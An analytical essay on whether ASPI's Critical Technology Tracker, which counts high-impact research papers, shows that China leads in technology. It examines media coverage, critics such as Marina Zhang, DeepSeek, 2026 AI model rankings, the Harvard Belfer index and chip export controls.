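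Other coverage presented China's lead in research as a lead in technology. Asia Times' *China cries foul after topping ASPI tech rankings*, about the same update, opens by saying that China "now leads the world in nearly 90%" of critical technologies, and never explains that ASPI counts papers. The South China Morning Post's *China leads US in global competition for key emerging technologies, study finds* (2023) begins with a "stunning lead" in 37 technologies, although the summary above it correctly refers to high-impact research. In Fortune, the headline of Prakash's *As America obsesses over ChatGPT, it's losing the race with China* (2023) says America is losing in "37 out of 44 key areas". ChatGPT is a product of natural language processing, one of the seven fields in which ASPI had the United States ahead.

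The shortened version also reached the US Congress. In testimony there, the German Marshall Fund's *Ensuring US Leadership in the Critical and Emerging Technologies* cautioned that "there is no definitive accounting", then cited ASPI for China's "global leads in 37 out of the 44 technology areas". ITIF's *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025) likewise describes China as "leading in 57" of 64 technologies. This worries ITIF because it sees these technologies as the key input to advanced industries. But it also draws on evidence from outside the tracker, such as battery supply and clinical trials, and it describes China's AI output only as "near-peer".

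ASPI's wording encourages readers to treat a lead in research as a lead in technology. The first report begins by claiming that Western democracies "are losing the global technological competition", and its summary says that only seven of the 44 technologies are "currently led by a democratic country". Gaida and colleagues called the findings a "wake-up call" and warned of a Chinese "stranglehold" on the supply of some technologies, though only if China also turned its research into products and manufactured them efficiently. The headline of ASPI's March 2026 update describes China as "moving towards monopoly", but the rating behind it measures only how concentrated the papers are. Readers don't learn until the fifth paragraph that the tracker does not measure "a country's current level in any particular technology".

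### When research runs ahead of products

ASPI has stated the limits of its data since the first edition. Gaida and colleagues wrote that the data would not show how quickly people adopt a technology, how much each country invests in it or which inventions end up in factories. They also called the step from research to technology "difficult and complicated".

The main example in ASPI's report was the jet engine. China had by far the most high-impact papers on advanced aircraft engines, but its engines were reportedly unreliable, and it depended on American and Swedish companies for the steel in their bearings. Making a very reliable engine takes practical know-how that researchers don't need to write a good paper. One of the report's reviewers compared China's position to being good at origami but unable to make decent paper.

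China has since widened its research lead in the field. In 2019–2023 it had 63.1% of the high-impact papers, nine times the runner-up's share, and all ten of the top institutions. Wong Leung and colleagues found that China overtook the United States in yearly papers in 2011, but that the United States stayed ahead in yearly patent filings until 2019. As late as December 2025, David Lin of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) told You that Chinese engines had "yet to match the performance, reliability or durability" of the best American and European ones.

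Wong Leung and colleagues argue that China is sometimes ahead in research because it is behind in products and is spending heavily to catch up. They put several military technologies in this group, including the detection of hypersonic missiles. In drones, by contrast, China is strong in both research and products, and makes 90% of the commercial drones used in the United States. The number of American papers may also have fallen in some fields because researchers moved their work into classified or company laboratories.

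This explanation is plausible, but it makes the tracker hard to test. When China has a large research lead, ASPI can credit the research if China's products are good and say that China is still catching up if they are poor. Readers cannot tell from the paper count alone which explanation applies to a given technology, and ASPI does not say how long catching up should take.

### The argument from industry

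Marina Zhang made the most detailed argument against treating a lead in research output as dominance in technology. She called this "equivocation" in *Chinese tech dominance more myth than reality* (2023).

According to Zhang, industrial research drives innovation, and companies build up the necessary experience slowly. Chinese companies started late, and in established industries such as semiconductors and pharmaceuticals they also face "patent thickets", dense sets of overlapping patents that newcomers must license or work around. Chinese universities rewarded publication, and Zhang said less than 4% of their research output had become industrial innovation, a much lower share than in most industrial countries. Zhang concluded that American technology giants still dominated both research and innovation in AI.

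Zhang was right about AI companies, as later model rankings confirm. The 4% figure is harder to use, because Zhang gives neither a source nor figures for other countries. Even a low rate could produce many inventions in a country that does as much research as China. Pharmaceuticals now look like a poor example too, since Harvard's Belfer Center described China as dominant in pharmaceutical production in its June 2025 *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*.

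Chinese companies rank low for high-impact research in ASPI's data, which seems to support Zhang on industry. But a company can be strong in a market while publishing little, so its rank by papers, like a country's, shows little about its products. Huawei was the highest-ranked Chinese company in advanced radio communications in 2019–2023, at only 58th, yet SCSP's *Gaps Analysis 2025 Report* (2025) describes China's lead in 5G infrastructure as "daunting".

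SCSP, which helped pay for the tracker, judged in January 2025 that the United States led in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology. Wong Leung and colleagues had found that China was publishing nearly five times as much high-impact research in synthetic biology as the United States. SCSP gave more weight to American companies, international collaboration and innovation in foundational technologies.

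The researchers interviewed in You's Nature article mostly accepted ASPI's trend but disagreed about its meaning. Steven Hai, a political economist at Xi'an Jiaotong–Liverpool University in Suzhou, said that the tracker measures a country's academic momentum well but cannot reflect its overall capacity to innovate. Hai also warned against reading the results as "a collapse of American power". Wang Yanbo, of the University of Hong Kong, said that the choice of technologies matters because China is more likely to lead in new fields, where it has concentrated its efforts, than in established ones such as chips. If Wang is right, the number of technologies in which China leads depends partly on how many new fields ASPI includes.

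Ilaria Mazzocco, who researches Chinese industrial policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, was more impressed. She said China's "incredible progress" was visible in research and development as well as in publications. Patents offer some support for this view. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, compared the patented breakthroughs of China, the United States and the European Union, and how fast each replicates the others' breakthroughs. It concluded, with some caveats, that China "appears to be succeeding in AI".

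### Did the tracker foresee DeepSeek?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese company, announced an AI model that rivalled leading American ones at a reportedly low cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. Within days, *Could've seen it coming*, an article in ASPI's *The Strategist*, called the advance "foreseeable" from the tracker, citing China's large lead in machine learning and its near tie with the United States in natural language processing.

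ASPI made this claim after the event, but its report from the previous August contains something close to a forecast. In it, Wong Leung and colleagues wrote that the best language models showed American strength, and that China was trying to catch up and "clearly making gains". They did not predict that a small company would get so close, or do so cheaply.

The two fields ASPI cited also suggest different things about China's position in AI. Natural language processing is the closer match for DeepSeek, which builds language models, and the near tie in that field fits a Chinese company slightly behind the American leaders. In machine learning, China had 2.4 times the American share. If capability followed papers in proportion, that would suggest China was well ahead in AI, which it was not. The Strategist itself conceded that the AI industry was "still weighted in favour of the US".

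ASPI says strong research leads to technology because strong universities train people whom companies then hire. Its best evidence is the staff of DeepSeek. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the core research team was "all local", with nobody who had trained or worked abroad for long. Several of DeepSeek's main researchers had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which ASPI ranked second in the world in machine learning and third in natural language processing.

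Other analysts also took DeepSeek's research seriously. In a paper reported by Fortune (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS found that the company's innovations were real improvements to algorithms and model design, and that some were "genuinely new". Marina Zhang, the tracker's critic, reached a similar view. In *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies*, Sun and Zhang (2025) credited a new generation of Chinese entrepreneurs who put foundational research ahead of quick profits. Zhang had argued in 2023 that China needed this combination of long-term research and entrepreneurship. DeepSeek therefore shows that Chinese research can produce excellent technology, but one company is not enough evidence to judge how often this happens.

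### Chinese and American models in 2026

Since then Chinese models have stayed close to the American ones without overtaking them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines the results of several benchmarks into an index. Its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the two best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were both Chinese and scored 54 on this index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 60, and the best models from Google and Anthropic scored 57.

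In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that the model scored just behind the top two on the index, both American. scaling01 (2026) reviewed 35 of Moonshot's own published benchmark results in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

By mid-2026, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but according to the State of AI Report none had taken and held first place. China is ahead in open-weight models, where Counterpoint Research found no Western model as capable as China's Kimi K3.

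The United States has a clearer lead in the number of notable AI models. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports that Stanford counted 40 released in 2024 from the United States, 15 from China and three from Europe. The American lead of 2.7 to 1 is about as large as China's lead in machine-learning papers in 2019–2023.

In 2026, the country that leads the tracker in high-impact AI papers does not have the best AI technology. China does fit a weaker reading of the tracker, that a country with a great deal of highly cited research becomes a serious competitor. But someone who had never seen the tracker could have predicted the same from China's huge workforce and large investments in technology.

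India and France are a harder test for the weaker reading, because research output did not predict which of them would build the better models. In 2019–2023, India was among the top five countries in 45 of ASPI's 64 technologies, while France was in the top five in only three. India had also overtaken Germany and the United Kingdom in yearly papers on natural language processing. But the Belfer Center compared countries by their number of highly accurate AI models and found France and China next after the United States, though far behind. It said that a shortage of computing power was holding India back. France has Mistral, a company known for its open-source language models.

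### An index that counts other inputs

The ASPI tracker and Harvard's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (Rosenbach, Baltussen and colleagues, 2025) agree more than they seem to, because the index includes a measure much like ASPI's. The index ranked the United States first in all five sectors it compared, including AI. MoneyWeek's *China takes the lead in the global AI tech race* (2025) treated the two rankings as conflicting answers to whether China was already ahead in technology.

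The Harvard index scores AI on eight components. Money and "human capital" have the largest weights, followed by algorithms, computing power, data and the accuracy of a country's top models. Regulation and international influence count for less. The Belfer Center measures human capital by the number of high-impact scientific publications. China ranks first on this component, Europe second and the United States third. The United States ranks first overall because it is far ahead in money, computing power and algorithms. Europe does about as well as China in computing power and algorithms.

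The overall result depends on how much weight each component gets, and users can change the weights on the index's website. The index includes the accuracy of existing models, so it measures present success as well as the means to future success. This makes it a better guide than the tracker to who is ahead now, but not necessarily to who will be ahead in ten years. Rosenbach and colleagues themselves expect China's strength in data and human capital to help it close the gap, if it can overcome American export controls.

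### Chips, money and time

Export controls could explain how China might lead in AI research, as ASPI's figures suggest, without leading in AI technology. Companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train and run the strongest AI models. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, had been unable to sell those machines to China since 2019. Wong Leung and colleagues judged that such measures were hindering China's progress in several AI fields.

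If limited computing power is holding China back, its companies should do best where clever design can make up for a shortage of chips. Allen's description of DeepSeek's innovations fits this. Sun and Zhang point out that DeepSeek had also stockpiled less powerful Nvidia chips before the United States banned their sale to China. Wong Leung and colleagues report that Chinese institutes obtained restricted chips through little-known companies. But the export controls cannot explain the whole gap, because American companies also have more money and keep much of their best research unpublished.

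In chips, too, China's research lead has not yet ended its dependence on others. China overtook the United States in yearly high-impact papers on chip design and manufacturing around 2020. But its leading manufacturer, SMIC, had to repeat a production step four times to make a chip that still fell well short of the most advanced ones. The Belfer Center found that China had no viable alternative to the AI chips designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC in Taiwan. Yet ASPI's *CTT Sample Technology Snapshot* on AI hardware and accelerators, based on papers from 2021–2025, raises the prospect of American "technology dependency and supply-chain vulnerability". It also rates the field's monopoly risk as high, although the field was not among the four AI technologies that ASPI rated high in March 2026. ASPI may have changed its definition or moved the field to another category.

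According to Fortune, Allen thought it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than a year or two, even with extremely aggressive export controls, but still considered such controls perhaps the best way to keep any lead.

ASPI can reply that a lead in research takes time to become a lead in technology. In electric batteries, China's research pulled away from America's after 2013, and by 2022 China made most of the world's batteries. In aircraft engines, China has published more papers each year since 2011, but its engines are still worse. China passed the United States in yearly machine-learning papers in 2017, nine years ago. That is about as long as batteries took and less time than engines have already taken. On that comparison, it is too early to say that ASPI's prediction has failed.

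But AI research reaches the market faster than research on jet engines. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is built on it, in 2022. With delays of that length, China's lead in machine-learning papers should already be having an effect, and may partly explain the quality of its recent models. ASPI could make its prediction testable by stating which technologies it expects China to lead in practice, and by what year. Its projections to 2030 cover only the number of papers.
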